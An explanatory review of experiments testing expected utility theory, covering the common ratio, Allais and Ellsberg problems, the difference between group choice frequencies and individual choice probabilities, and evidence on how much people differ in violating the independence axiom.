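# Individual differences in decision experiments and what choice frequencies say about choice probabilities

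## What does an experiment on expected utility record, and what does a theory predict?

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and decision theory of how a person chooses between options with uncertain outcomes. Psychologists and economists have tested it since the early 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between pairs of gambles. They usually report the percentage of participants who chose each gamble, but the theory describes one person. To use a percentage as evidence for or against the theory, researchers must first work out what the individual participants would have to be like to produce it. This is hard because people differ a great deal in these experiments, and the same person often answers the same question differently on different occasions.

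### Expected utility and the independence axiom

A lottery is a list of possible prizes and their probabilities, which add up to 1. Many of the lotteries in these experiments pay either a single prize or nothing. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) writes such a lottery as (x, p), where p is the chance of receiving x and 1 − p is the chance of receiving 0. A sure payment of 3,000 is then (3,000, 1).

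According to expected utility theory, a person assigns a number u(x), called the utility, to every prize x. They multiply each utility by the probability of the prize, add up the products and choose the lottery with the highest total. If u(0) is 0, the lottery (x, p) is worth p·u(x). Utility functions may differ from person to person, so two people can both maximise expected utility and still choose differently. Someone for whom 4,000 is barely better than 3,000 will be cautious, while someone whose utility rises in proportion to money will take the lottery with the higher average payout.

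John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person chooses in this way exactly when the person's preferences obey a few axioms. The preferences have to rank all lotteries without going round in circles, they must not jump when a probability changes very slightly, and they must satisfy the independence axiom. This last is the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers. In symbols, for any lotteries L, M and N and any λ above 0 and up to 1:

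L is better than M exactly when λL + (1 − λ)N is better than λM + (1 − λ)N.

The mixture λL + (1 − λ)N is a lottery in which the person plays L with probability λ and N otherwise. The argument for the axiom is that if N comes up, the choice between L and M made no difference, and if it does not, the person faces the original choice between L and M.

### The common ratio problem

Let N be the lottery that pays nothing for certain. Mixing a one-prize lottery with N only cuts the chance of winning, and this gives a simple test. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used it in *Prospect Theory* (1979), with these options and results:

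| Option | What it offers | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 for sure | 80% |
| B | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| C | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% |
| D | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

People chose between A and B, and between C and D. The options C and D are A and B with both winning probabilities multiplied by 0.25, so the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same. An expected-utility maximiser takes

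A over B when u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000), and

C over D when 0.25·u(3,000) > 0.25 × 0.8·u(4,000).

Dividing the second line by 0.25 gives the first, so anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D, and anyone who prefers B must prefer D, whatever their utility function. For a cautious person whose utility is the square root of the money, the expected utility is about 54.8 for A and 50.6 for B, and about 13.7 for C and 12.6 for D, so that person takes A and C. For someone whose utility is proportional to money, the figures are 3,000 for A and 3,200 for B, and 750 for C and 800 for D, so that person takes B and D.

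The common ratio effect is the pattern that the algebra excludes: A from the first pair and D from the second.

Differences in taste cannot reconcile expected utility theory with these results if each person's tastes stay fixed and nobody makes mistakes. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* uses a similar pair of problems, in which people choose first between $8 for sure and an 80% chance of $10, and then between a 25% chance of $8 and a 20% chance of $10. If everyone maximises expected utility without error, the share who choose the sure $8 must equal the share who choose the 25% chance of $8. Likewise, with Kahneman and Tversky's prizes, if 80 people in a hundred have a u(3,000) greater than 0.8·u(4,000), those 80 choose both A and C. The group can contain any mix of cautious and bold people, but the share choosing A must equal the share choosing C. Kahneman and Tversky found 80% for A and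 35% for C. If choices contain noise, the prediction depends on the kind of noise.

### The common consequence and Ellsberg problems

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the other well-known test of independence in 1953. People first choose between $1 million for sure and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. The second pair differs from the first only in replacing an 89% chance of $1 million, which both options shared, with an 89% chance of nothing. The shared part cancels, so in each pair an expected-utility maximiser compares 0.11·u($1 million) with 0.10·u($5 million). Many people nevertheless choose the sure million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second, a pattern known as the common consequence effect. Writers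 also call it the "Allais paradox", and often use that name for the common ratio effect too.

People know the probabilities in both of these problems. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes problems in which they do not. In one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between winning $100 on red and winning $100 on black, and then between winning on "red or yellow" and winning on "black or yellow". They very often bet on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second. The first bet implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the opposite, so no set of probabilities fits both. This pattern violates the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence in Leonard Savage's version of the theory, where a person's probabilities have to be inferred from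 their bets. Ellsberg's other problem has two urns of red and black balls, one with 50 of each and one with 100 balls in an unknown ratio. Most people prefer to draw from the 50–50 urn whichever colour wins, a small minority prefer the unknown urn, and some do not care.

Ellsberg gave no percentages. He relied on many answers he had collected informally, often from fellow theorists, some of whom he named. Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", Howard Raiffa broke them and felt guilty, and Savage himself was among those who chose to keep violating his own principle. Even in this small group of experts, most preferred the known urn but some did not.

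### From one person's probability to a group's frequency

Choice frequencies and choice probabilities are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1. A choice frequency is the observed share of choices that went to an option, counted over people, repetitions or both. Kahneman and Tversky's 80% is a choice frequency. A choice probability is the chance, according to a model, that a given person picks the option on a given occasion. It is 1 or 0 for an error-free expected-utility maximiser with a definite preference, and in between for someone who wavers or makes mistakes.

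One identity connects them. Number the people in the group from 1 to n, and let p_i be the probability that person i takes A. Score each choice 1 for A and 0 for B. The expected score of person i is then 1 × p_i + 0 × (1 − p_i) = p_i. The group's choice frequency is the sum of the scores divided by n, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected frequency P is

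P = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n.

The expected frequency is the average of the individual probabilities. The derivation needs no assumption about why people choose as they do, or even that they choose independently of one another. But an average does not determine the numbers that went into it. Here are three groups of 100 people, all with P = 0.7:

| Group | Individual probabilities of taking A | Average |
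|---|---|---|
| All alike | 100 people at 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Two camps | 70 people at 1, 30 people at 0 | (70 + 0) / 100 = 0.7 |
| A spread | 20 people at 0.4, 30 at 0.6, 30 at 0.8, 20 at 1 | (8 + 18 + 24 + 20) / 100 = 0.7 |

Everyone in the group of two camps is certain which option to take, and no one in that group or the spread-out group has a 70% chance of taking A.

A larger sample does not help if each person chooses only once. Suppose a researcher draws 100 people at random from a large population made up in one of these three ways and records one choice from each. Each choice is A with probability 0.7 in all three cases, so the number of A choices follows the same binomial distribution, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of about 4.6. The researcher would need repeated choices from the same people to tell the three populations apart.

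### What the design adds

Testing independence requires two choice problems. In a between-subject design, one group chooses between A and B and another group chooses between C and D. In a within-subject design, the same people answer both problems.

Between-subject data consist only of two choice frequencies. Echenique and Tserenjigmid hold that such data are useful only to the extent that the subjects share some preferences. This is right if the aim is to learn whether people in general prefer A to B, but it seems too strict for a test of error-free expected utility. If subjects are randomly assigned to problems, that theory predicts equal frequencies for A and C even when no two subjects have the same tastes. Frequencies as far apart as 80% and 35% would reject that prediction for the group as a whole, but they would not show how many subjects violated the theory.

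A within-subject design supplies the missing part, as a Japanese twin study shows. In *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, 1,199 people answered both questions of an Allais problem, where A is again the sure option and D the riskier option of the second pair:

| | Took C | Took D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took A | 215 (18%) | 593 (49%) | 808 (67%) |
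| Took B | 74 (6%) | 317 (26%) | 391 (33%) |
| Total | 289 (24%) | 910 (76%) | 1,199 |

A between-subject experiment would have yielded only the totals, 67% for A and 76% for D, which imply that between 43% and 67% of people would choose the combination AD. The inner cells show that the figure is 49%. They also show that 44% of the respondents were consistent with expected utility, some cautious (AC) and some bold (BD), and that 6% violated it in the opposite direction (BC). The study describes this last group as people who chose randomly, but one answer to each question cannot establish that. Anyone who did choose by tossing a coin would be equally likely to land in each of the four cells, so if all 74 people in the BC cell were tossing coins, about as many coin-tossers should be in each of the other cells, including the Allais cell (AD).

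Opposite violations also cancel in the totals. The frequency of A minus the frequency of C always equals the share of AD people minus the share of BC people. Here the first difference is 67 − 24 and the second is 49 − 6, both 43 points. If as many people had chosen BC as AD, the two frequencies would have been equal and the group would have looked like a group of expected-utility maximisers. The identity for P implies the same cancellation, because the expected gap between the two frequencies is the average, over people, of each person's probability of taking A minus their probability of taking C, and positive and negative differences offset each other.

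*Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* tested the independence axiom with several scaled-down versions of the same choice. A number of the human participants violated the axiom, but the participants' averaged choices showed no significant violation. This would happen if violations in opposite directions cancelled out, or if too few people violated the axiom to change the average significantly. We can't tell from the average which explanation is correct.

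*The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research* (Regenwetter and Robinson, 2017) lists three fairly common ways researchers get from preferences to frequencies. Some count the choices, over all participants and problems, that fit a predicted pattern. Others compare the majority choice in each problem with that pattern, and still others count the problems in which two experimental conditions differ significantly in the predicted direction. None of these methods requires researchers to state the individual p_i.

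Stating them means answering three questions. The first is whether the p_i cluster around P, pile up at 0 and 1, or spread out. The second is what produces them. Echenique and Tserenjigmid name two sources of randomness in choice data, differences in preference between people and variation within one person, who may make mistakes or may like to randomise. Both can be present in the same data. The third question is whether any single number can represent the whole set. There is reason to doubt this even where the group results are solid. In *Replications will not help*, a comment on a successful large-scale repetition of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin point out that individuals typically show not much more than half of the paradoxes that prospect theory predicts. An imaginary participant who gave the majority's answer to every problem would show nearly all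 of them.

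## How much do people differ in whether they violate expected utility?

A person who answers one Allais problem makes two choices, which are too few to distinguish a lasting preference from a mistake. To find out who violates expected utility, and by how much, researchers have to collect dozens of choices from each participant and test each participant separately. They can't just pool everyone's choices, because Si (2026) points out that when economists fit a single set of preferences to different people's choices, differences between those people can by themselves produce violations of the standard models of random choice.

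### A separate model for each person

In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) gave 80 subjects 100 choices between two gambles, then repeated the same choices on a second occasion. They assumed "that all subjects are different" (quoted in Harrison and Rutström, 2009, *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*) and fitted 11 preference functions to each person's 200 answers.

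A preference function is a formula that gives every gamble a score. The simplest is risk neutrality, which scores a gamble by its average payout. Expected utility adds a utility function, and most of the others add something more, such as weights that distort the probabilities. Because people often answer a repeated question differently, Orme and Hey added a random error to each comparison. The result is a Fechner model, in which the chance of choosing a gamble rises with its utility advantage over the other.

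A function that generalises expected utility always fits at least as well as expected utility, because some values of its extra parameters reduce it to expected utility. Orme and Hey therefore used likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would usually produce. They compared the generalisations with one another using the Akaike criterion, which penalises a function for each added parameter.

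Expected utility fitted as well as the alternatives for almost 40% of the subjects and worse than at least one alternative for the rest, according to the summary in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007). Violations became less common with repetition.

The 40% is a rough estimate of how many people follow the theory. A test at the usual 5% level wrongly rejects expected utility for one in twenty of the people who follow it, and testing each person against several alternatives raises that share. But 200 noisy answers are not many for estimating several parameters, so the tests probably missed some real departures. A statistically better fit shows that a person departs from expected utility, but not whether the departure is large enough to matter.

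### Choices on a budget line

Choi and colleagues used a task in which each choice carries more information. Their 93 subjects, students and staff at Berkeley, each made 50 choices on a computer. In each round, the subject saw a graph with a straight line from one axis to the other. The axes stood for two accounts, X and Y, and each point on the line gave a number of tokens for each account. After the subject clicked on a point, the computer picked one account at random, and the subject earned the tokens in it. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the subject 50 cents for each token earned in that round.

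The slope of the line set the price of one account's tokens in terms of the other's, and the computer drew a new line each round. For about half of the subjects, the two accounts were equally likely to pay. In that group, a very cautious person would always put the same number of tokens in both accounts, and someone who cared only about the average payout would put everything in the cheaper one.

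Economists test consistency by inferring that a person who picks A when B would have cost less prefers A, because they could have had B with something extra. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, such preferences cannot form a cycle. The economist Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits all of them. That function need not have the expected-utility form, so GARP tests only whether the person has a stable ranking, a requirement economists call ordering.

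Here is a violation with two budgets:

| | Price of an X token | Price of a Y token | Budget | Choice (X, Y) | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 | A = (40, 30) | B costs 95 |
| Problem 2 | 2 | 3 | 180 | B = (75, 10) | A costs 170 |

Someone who makes both choices prefers A to B in problem 1 and B to A in problem 2. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the largest fraction by which one can multiply all the budgets to make the contradictions disappear. If the budget in problem 1 falls just below 95, the person can no longer afford B, so choosing A no longer reveals a preference for A over B. The index is therefore 0.95, which economists interpret as the person wasting up to 5% of the budget through inconsistency.

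The same example shows how pooling choices can mislead researchers. Suppose the accounts are equally likely, and A and B come from two different people. A is the best choice in problem 1 for an expected-utility maximiser with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 2.4, and B is the best choice in problem 2 for one with a coefficient of about 0.2. (The coefficient is 0 for someone who cares only about the average payout and is higher for more cautious people.) Both people follow the theory, but a researcher who treated them as one person would give that person a score of 0.95.

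A high score means little if it is easy to reach by accident. Choi and colleagues checked this by simulating 25,000 subjects who clicked on random points of the line, for experiments of different lengths:

| Choices per simulated subject | No violation of GARP | Index above 0.95 | Index above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

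With 50 choices, the random subjects averaged 0.60. Most real subjects scored far higher, and only nine of the 93 scored below 0.80.

The consistent subjects chose in very different ways. One almost always put equal amounts in the two accounts. Another spent nearly the same sum on each, as an expected-utility maximiser with a logarithmic utility function would. A third put everything into the cheaper account when the prices were far apart and equal amounts into both when they were close. Expected utility can explain either part of the third subject's behaviour, but not both together.

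Choi and colleagues then fitted a function with two parameters to 80 of the subjects. When the two payoffs are equally likely, the lower one counts α times as much as the higher, so α is 1 under expected utility and greater than 1 for people who are averse to disappointment. The other parameter is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Estimated α was above 1 for 56 of the 80 subjects. Choi and colleagues judged that over half of their subjects were significantly averse to disappointment and that expected utility approximated the rest well. Risk aversion varied even more. A quarter of the estimates were below 0.23, the median was 0.48, and one in twenty was above 3.8. A few extreme estimates pulled the mean up to 1.66, well above three quarters of the estimates.

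These estimates depend on the utility function the researchers assumed. When Choi and colleagues replaced the power function behind these figures with an exponential one, the median α fell from 1.115 to 1.000, the value for expected utility. Under the power function, the subject with the nearly perfect logarithmic pattern got an estimate of 1.64 because of a few stray choices, though the rest of that person's choices did not support a departure from expected utility. Counting violators by their parameter estimates is therefore risky.

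### Ordering, dominance and independence

Allais-type problems rest on the assumption that people have a stable ranking of options and do not choose options that are plainly worse than others. If that is wrong, some apparent violations of the independence axiom may result from a more basic failure. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested all these requirements together, without assuming any particular utility function. The researchers gave 168 undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA 50 budgets each, with three equally likely accounts instead of two. They computed each subject's efficiency index three times, each time placing stricter conditions on the utility function that had to fit the choices.

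The ordering score allows any continuous and increasing utility function. The dominance score also requires the function to respect first-order stochastic dominance, which means ranking one option above another whenever the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose that in problem 1 above, with equal odds, someone buys 30 X tokens and 35 Y tokens for 100. Buying 35 X tokens and 30 Y tokens would give the same payoffs with the same chances for only 95. Based on this choice alone, the person's ordering score is 1, because there is no other choice for it to conflict with, but the dominance score is 0.95.

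For the expected-utility score, the function must have the form

⅓u(x₁) + ⅓u(x₂) + ⅓u(x₃),

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the tokens in the three accounts. How a person trades off the first two accounts then cannot depend on what is in the third. This is the counterpart of independence in the budget task. Each condition includes the previous one, so the scores can only stay the same or fall. The distribution across people was:

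| Score | Subjects with a perfect score | Subjects above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

The average dominance score was 0.875 and the average expected-utility score was 0.852. Failures of ordering and dominance therefore lowered scores by 0.125 on average, and scores fell by only another 0.023 when Dembo and colleagues added the expected-utility form. The loss from ordering and dominance was larger than the additional loss for 143 of the 168 subjects (85%), and more than twice as large for 125 (74%). For 65 subjects (39%), adding the expected-utility form did not lower the score at all.

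This is awkward for the theories economists developed in response to Allais. Rank-dependent utility, for example, lets the weight of a payoff depend on whether it is the best or the worst on offer, but it still assumes ordering and dominance. It can therefore improve on the fit of expected utility by at most the gap between a person's dominance score and expected-utility score, and for most of these subjects that gap was small.

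Dembo and colleagues drew 1,000 random halves of each subject's data and recomputed the scores to check whether individual results depended on a few choices. The loss from ordering and dominance was significantly larger for 142 subjects. The difference was also significant in the same direction for 89% of 956 people who had divided tokens between two equally likely accounts. Among 46 people who faced unequal odds, the two kinds of departure were about equally important.

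For 25 of the 168 subjects, the loss from the expected-utility form was at least as large as the loss from ordering and dominance. *Ever Since Allais* also describes a subject who bought equal amounts of two of the three kinds of token over a wide range of prices, sometimes the two cheaper ones and sometimes the two more expensive ones. Rank-dependent utility can produce this pattern, but expected utility cannot. Other subjects came close to expected utility but chose very differently from each other. One always divided the tokens equally, and another put nearly everything into the cheapest account.

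A person may violate independence even when the loss from the expected-utility form is small. The index depends on how far one has to cut every budget, so a failure that requires a large cut can hide another kind of failure that requires a smaller one. Suppose someone's dominance failures require a cut of 12%. Any violation of independence that a 12% cut would remove then has no effect on the expected-utility score. Dembo and colleagues acknowledge that a person with large failures of ordering or dominance may or may not also violate independence.

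They partly answer this objection by simulating subjects who respected dominance to a set degree but otherwise chose at random, so that large failures could hide smaller ones in the simulated data too. Real subjects still came closer to expected utility than simulated subjects with similar dominance scores. Among those with dominance scores above 0.95, the loss from ordering and dominance was the larger one for 65.5% of the real subjects and only 4.2% of the simulated ones. This is good evidence that the choices of the more consistent subjects had much of the structure that expected utility requires. The comparison is useless for scores between 0.80 and 0.85, because nearly all the simulated subjects met the criterion too.

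### When the probabilities are unknown

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. Each of the 154 subjects in that experiment also made 50 choices with three accounts. One account had a known one-in-three chance of paying. Subjects knew that the other two had a combined two-in-three chance, but not how it was divided between them.

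A person who dislikes unknown odds can put the same amount in both uncertain accounts, so that it makes no difference which of them pays. Theories of ambiguity aversion explain this by supposing that the person considers several sets of probabilities and gives extra weight to the unfavourable ones. Dembo and colleagues added a score for this broader class of theories. It requires dominance only with respect to what subjects knew about the odds, and treats the two uncertain accounts alike. Here are the scores of four subjects:

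| Subject's usual choice | Ordering | Several sets of probabilities | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the cheapest account | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Equal spending on all three accounts | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.660 |
| Equal amounts in two of the three accounts | 0.934 | 0.848 | 0.750 |

The group's expected-utility scores were about as high as in the experiment with known odds, and the two distributions did not differ significantly. But the reasons for falling short of 1 were different. For 80 subjects, the drop in score from the broader class to expected utility was larger than the drop from perfect consistency to the broader class, while for the other 74 the second drop was larger. When Dembo and colleagues repeated the comparison on random halves of the data, the difference between the two drops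 was significant for all but 14 people. Most subjects therefore belong clearly to one group or the other, which the overall average would not have shown.

Part of the contrast with known odds arises because the broader class of theories is more flexible than the one in *Ever Since Allais*, so more subjects were bound to fit it well. Dembo and colleagues simulated random choices again to check whether flexibility explained the whole contrast. The extra flexibility improved the fit more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones, which suggests that many of the real subjects were averse to unknown odds.

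No single alternative to expected utility suited everyone either. One model had a single parameter for ambiguity aversion. Another rule kept equal probabilities for the three accounts but dropped the expected-utility form. The model fitted better for 42.9% of the subjects and the rule for 44.8%, and the two tied for the rest.

The results in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) were less favourable to expected utility. In each of two rounds, 127 students at the University of California, Irvine, were given 20 budgets to divide between two accounts. Which account paid depended in one round on the colour of a chip from a bag of 30 chips in unknown proportions, and in the other on the future course of a simulated stock price. Each round had three possible outcomes, and the middle one paid one account in half of the budgets and the other account in the rest. An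 expected-utility maximiser had to use the same probabilities throughout. Echenique and colleagues also gave the stock-price task to a general sample of American adults and analysed the 501 who used a desktop or laptop computer.

Most of the students satisfied GARP. None passed an exact test of expected utility with the stock price, and fewer than one in ten passed it with the chips. Among the 501 adults, 44.3% satisfied GARP and 1.8%, or nine people, passed the test of expected utility. The share that passed rose only to 2.0% under maxmin expected utility, which allows for ambiguity aversion by assuming that people judge each option by the least favourable probabilities they consider possible.

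These pass rates conflict less with the studies by Dembo and colleagues than they seem to. Nobody passed the exact test of expected utility in either of those experiments, but an exact test fails a person for one small error, so those who failed may have departed only slightly from expected utility. Echenique and colleagues also assumed that subjects do not like risk, so their test would reject an expected-utility maximiser who likes risk.

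Their measure of distance from expected utility is harder to dismiss. It measures how unevenly subjects would have to misjudge prices for the theory to fit their choices, and a value of 0 means that no misjudgement is necessary. The average was 1.5 for students in the stock-price task, which means that the error in relative prices could be up to 2.5 times as large in one choice as in another. The students also differed widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Unstable rankings are unlikely to explain most of the distance, because the students' average efficiency index for ordering was above 0.98, although a high score is easier to reach when the index comes from only ten budgets at a time. Nine in ten students bought less of an account when its price rose, but they adjusted less than the theory requires.

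We can't tell from these results how much of the shortfall was due to violations of independence, because about half of the students in the stock-price task, and 38% in the chip task, also failed a test that anyone who relies on a single set of probabilities should pass, whether or not they maximise expected utility. The failure of maxmin expected utility also does not rule out ambiguity aversion. With two accounts, a person who puts equal amounts in both avoids both ordinary risk and unknown odds, so we can't tell from the choice which one the person dislikes. The third account in *Ever since Ellsberg* makes it easier to tell the two apart.

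Failing one test of expected utility also doesn't reliably predict failing another. The same students answered standard Ellsberg questions, and 44% always chose the bag with known contents, even when the unknown one paid more. How far a student's choices in the budget task were from expected utility was only weakly related to these answers.

### Large violations behind a small average

An average loss, like a choice frequency, does not determine the individual values behind it. The average of 0.023 in the experiment with known odds could come from a group in which 90% of people lost nothing and 10% lost 0.23 each. But since nobody can lose less than 0, the average implies that at most 23% of the subjects lost 0.10 or more. Of the 168 subjects, 65 lost nothing, so the other 103 lost an average of about 0.038.

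The spread was wider with unknown odds. For each subject, Dembo and colleagues compared expected utility with the better of the ambiguity model and the equal-probability rule. The better alternative raised the score by 0.038 on average and 0.027 at the median, but by more than 0.05 for over a quarter of the subjects. Expected utility is thus a fair approximation for many of these people. It is a poor one for the person who put equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts, for whom the ambiguity model alone raised the score by 0.19, five times the average gain.

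A small loss is also evidence only about the kinds of violation that the budgets can reveal. With three equally likely accounts, the chance of getting at least a given payoff is always 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem uses chances of 80%, 25% and 20%. A person might value money in proportion to its amount and take all these probabilities at face value, except that they treat an 80% chance as 70%. This person would be a perfect expected-utility maximiser on the budgets but would show the common ratio effect in Kahneman and Tversky's problem. They would choose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, which they would value at 2,800, but would choose a 20% chance of 4,000, which they would value at 800, over a 25% chance of 3,000, which they would value at 750.

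## Why do people differ so much in these experiments?

Two people may choose differently because they have different tastes, because one of them made a mistake or found the question too hard, or because the task measures preferences unreliably. Carelessness and trouble with arithmetic can last as long as tastes do, so a lasting difference between two people's answers does not always mean that they want different things.

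### Stable tastes

The broadest evidence on who likes risk comes from surveys. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker and colleagues asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries to rate their own willingness to take risks and to make hypothetical choices between a gamble and a sure payment. On average, men, younger people and people who thought they were good at mathematics were more willing to take risks. Willingness to take risks varied more within countries than between them.

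A real difference between group averages can explain little of the variation among individuals. Suppose a sample is half men and half women, and their averages differ by 0.4 of the standard deviation within each sex. Each average then lies 0.2 from the overall average, so the variance between the sexes is 0.2² = 0.04, compared with 1 within them. Sex would account for 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, of the total variance.

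People may have stable tastes that age and sex do not predict. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) review studies that suggest willingness to take risks is one of them in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*. One study found that people's willingness to take risks in one context was correlated with their willingness in others. In another, a general factor explained a substantial part of the variation in questionnaire answers, but less of the variation in experimental choices.

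Expected utility theory allows any degree of caution, so tastes can explain violations of it only if people also differ in something else, such as how they treat probabilities or how much they fear regret. One way to check is to show people which of their choices violate the theory and ask whether they want to keep them.

### Mistakes that people would correct

Savage violated his own theory when he first saw Allais's problem. He later reversed one of his answers and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Several recent experiments have also given participants the chance to revise their answers.

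Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same choice in several forms that expected utility theory treats as equivalent. For example, they compared two investments once as a sequence of chances and once as a list of final amounts with their probabilities. When a student's answers conflicted, the computer showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could change one answer, both or neither. Students also saw pairs of answers that already agreed, so the researchers could check whether people change their answers just because someone asks.

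The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of their conflicting pairs to make them agree, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%. The students still differed at the end, when 33.8% had no inconsistencies and 14.9% had more than five.

When students explained a revision, they said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake the first time. In another 38.4%, they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. When they kept conflicting choices, they said in 56.8% of cases that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. In about a quarter, they said they liked some of the options equally.

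Some students chose differently between a safe and a risky investment depending on whether they had turned down a sure amount to get to that choice. This kind of inconsistency did not become less common, with a rate of 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. About as many of them became more cautious as became bolder, so no single explanation, such as a shared fear of regret, would fit them all.

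Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the revisions reduced the variance of the random errors in the students' choices by 70%, and they found no systematic change in average risk aversion. But a student can make two answers agree without discovering a settled preference. The students' first answers in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time, and their final answers matched only slightly more often, at 72.2%. Most students faced different amounts of money in the second session, but the match rate rose similarly, from 72.5% to 77.7%, for those who faced the same amounts.

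Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow. Subjects could let a rule make a choice for them or make it themselves. The rules included independence, five other axioms and the reverse of each axiom. Subjects selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed rules about 10% of the time. But in their own choices between lotteries, they violated the axioms they had selected about as often as the ones they had not selected.

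When subjects broke a rule they had selected, they could change their lottery choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict as it was:

| Rule | Violations | Changed lotteries to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
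| Reversed independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |

The rule of irrelevant alternatives is that someone who picks a lottery from a set of three should still pick it after one of the other two is removed. Most subjects who broke this rule corrected their choices. When subjects broke independence, they changed their lotteries about twice as often as they dropped the rule, but nearly half the time they kept both. In those cases they still wanted to follow the rule, so they had not clearly rejected it. Some subjects may have been tired. Overall, subjects left 31% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 40% at the last, though this difference could be due to chance.

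Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time, because the totals had given more weight to axioms with more questions and to subjects with more violations. If violations of an axiom are mistakes, subjects should correct them more readily than violations of its reverse. Bayle and colleagues found a significant difference only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The laboratory experiment had too few violations of reversed independence to rule out a moderate difference for independence. But in a larger online experiment that Nielsen and Rehbeck ran on independence alone, subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, both for the axiom and for its reverse. Subjects may therefore make some of the corrections because they want to obey whatever rule they have selected.

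Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may violate independence without noticing, because rules about mixtures of lotteries are harder to apply. They also repeated the experiment with 451 new participants and confirmed the original results, but only for irrelevant alternatives.

People may be more willing to stand by a violation when the problem gives them a reason for it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used this choice, where one random draw determines what both lotteries pay:

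| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the chance of €9 is 42% in the first and 38% in the second. The first is therefore better by the rule of dominance. But if the outcome falls in the last column, someone who chose the first lottery gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. A person who fears regretting the choice has a reason to choose the second.

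Herweg and colleagues gave 237 people in Bonn a series of problems designed to reveal such reasons. They left out the reversed rules, whose presence may have made the real axioms look more attractive, and let everyone revise all their choices. They checked whether each person violated each of four axioms and how the person responded. About a quarter of these person-axiom pairs contained a violation that they could clearly classify. In 70% of those, the person did not endorse the axiom and still violated it at the end. In the other 30%, the person endorsed the axiom and corrected the choices.

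About half of the participants each followed a single pattern across all four axioms. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% corrected every violation, and 52% stood by every violation. The 70% figure is not an estimate for Allais problems, because Herweg and colleagues did not test independence and chose problems in which a violation could seem sensible. Still, the contrast between people who corrected all their violations and those who stood by them all suggests that violations have different causes in different people.

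### Practice without feedback

Showing people a conflict in their answers may suggest to them that they ought to remove it. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, avoided this problem by simply repeating the questions. Their 308 subjects in St Andrews and Bonn faced 15 sets of two, three or four lotteries, five times each, without feedback. They could postpone a choice, at the risk of a small fee. The subjects' choices became more consistent:

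| Share of subjects whose choices in the round | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| fitted a strict ranking of the lotteries | 34% | 57.5% |
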